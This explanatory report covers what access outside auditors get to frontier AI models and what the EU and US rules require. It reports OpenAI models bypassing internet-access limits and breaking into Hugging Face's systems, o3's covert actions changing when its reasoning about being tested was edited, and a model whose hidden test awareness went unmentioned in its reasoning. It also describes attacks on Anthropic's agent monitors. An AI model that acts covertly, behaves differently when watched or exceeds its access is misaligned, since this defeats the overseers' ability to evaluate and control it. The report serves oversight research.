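Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that auditors need deeper access because models can recognise tests. In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing the model's reasoning about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experimenters had to edit the model's written reasoning, which an ordinary interface does not allow.

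The written reasoning can also leave out information that appears in the activations. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in Mythos Preview's activations 6.5% of the time, but the model mentioned it only 0.8% of the time.

Apollo's minimum list for outside evaluators covers raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and activations. It also includes "steerable endpoints", which let an evaluator suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness if the developer does so in its own tests. The list doesn't include input gradients or custom losses, so an evaluator with everything on it might still be unable to run GCG or optimise a soft prompt.

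Apollo also wants outside auditors to get access equivalent to what a developer used in its own evaluations, unless the developer can show that the auditors don't need it. This could include gradients if the developer's own testers had used them.

In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* shifted the argument from how much access auditors get to when they get it. During internal testing, OpenAI models had bypassed limits on their internet access and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A gradient attack on the finished model would have had the same limitation.

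### What they received

METR, a non-profit evaluator, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved, so being on site did not guarantee even black-box access, let alone gradients.

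The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have varied just as much. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. By the time the review appeared in October, Anthropic had brought six METR employees into its offices. According to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, they have the same access to internal systems as an employee. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Neither account establishes whether METR can compute gradients, since employees' own permissions may differ.

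OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The table shows the access to models and records described in the published terms, including OpenAI's terms as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training.

| Organisation | Task | Access named | Gradients named? |
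|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, tools and computing time for its own tests | No |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform | No |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sampling from checkpoints, transcripts of training and tests, monitoring records | No |
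| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Raw reasoning from a handful of models, transcripts, some of Transluce's own tools | No |

METR's terms are the clearest. Sampling from a checkpoint means generating text with it, so this is black-box access, though to an unusual set of models. METR may design its own experiments to draw out bad behaviour, but only within the agreed access. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second test of its monitoring systems, and refers to METR's October proposal for such assessments. Agents can run this kind of test without gradients by trying to get harmful actions past the monitor, but gradients through the monitor would help find actions it misses.

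Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot lasts six weeks. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", with the right to explain publicly the limits of their work. The promised "tools" could include software that computes gradients, but the published terms don't commit OpenAI to that. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the limits on access could leave Apollo without a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

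Goodfire probably has the deepest access to the models, since its staff specialise in studying activations and many of their methods use gradients. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The public may therefore learn least from Goodfire, even though it is the organisation best placed to run white-box attacks.

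Critics had expected more, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Most of the complaints in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) concern contact with staff and internal messages, not gradients. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Until then, outside auditors who want to use gradients against its closed models may have to rely on transfer attacks.

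### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to provide gradients. Apollo Research points out that, under Appendix 3.4, adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators includes activations, gradients and output scores "as appropriate". Appendix 3.5 requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators carry out tests under Appendix 3. An outside auditor could argue that this entitles them to the same access, though a developer could answer that gradients are not appropriate in that case.

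Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On their reading, black-box access can be enough for a minor model update, and gradients belong to the most demanding standard. They expect the standards to change over time. Apollo wants official guidance on what now counts as state-of-the-art access, which would settle the question faster than waiting for practice to change.

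American rules focus more on requiring an auditor than on what the auditor may run. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The provisions that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes don't specify how much access to the model the auditor must get, and an auditor could check much of a company's compliance from documents and interviews.

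OpenAI presents its November agreements with the four organisations as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If that is right, a company can meet those commitments without promising any auditor access to gradients.
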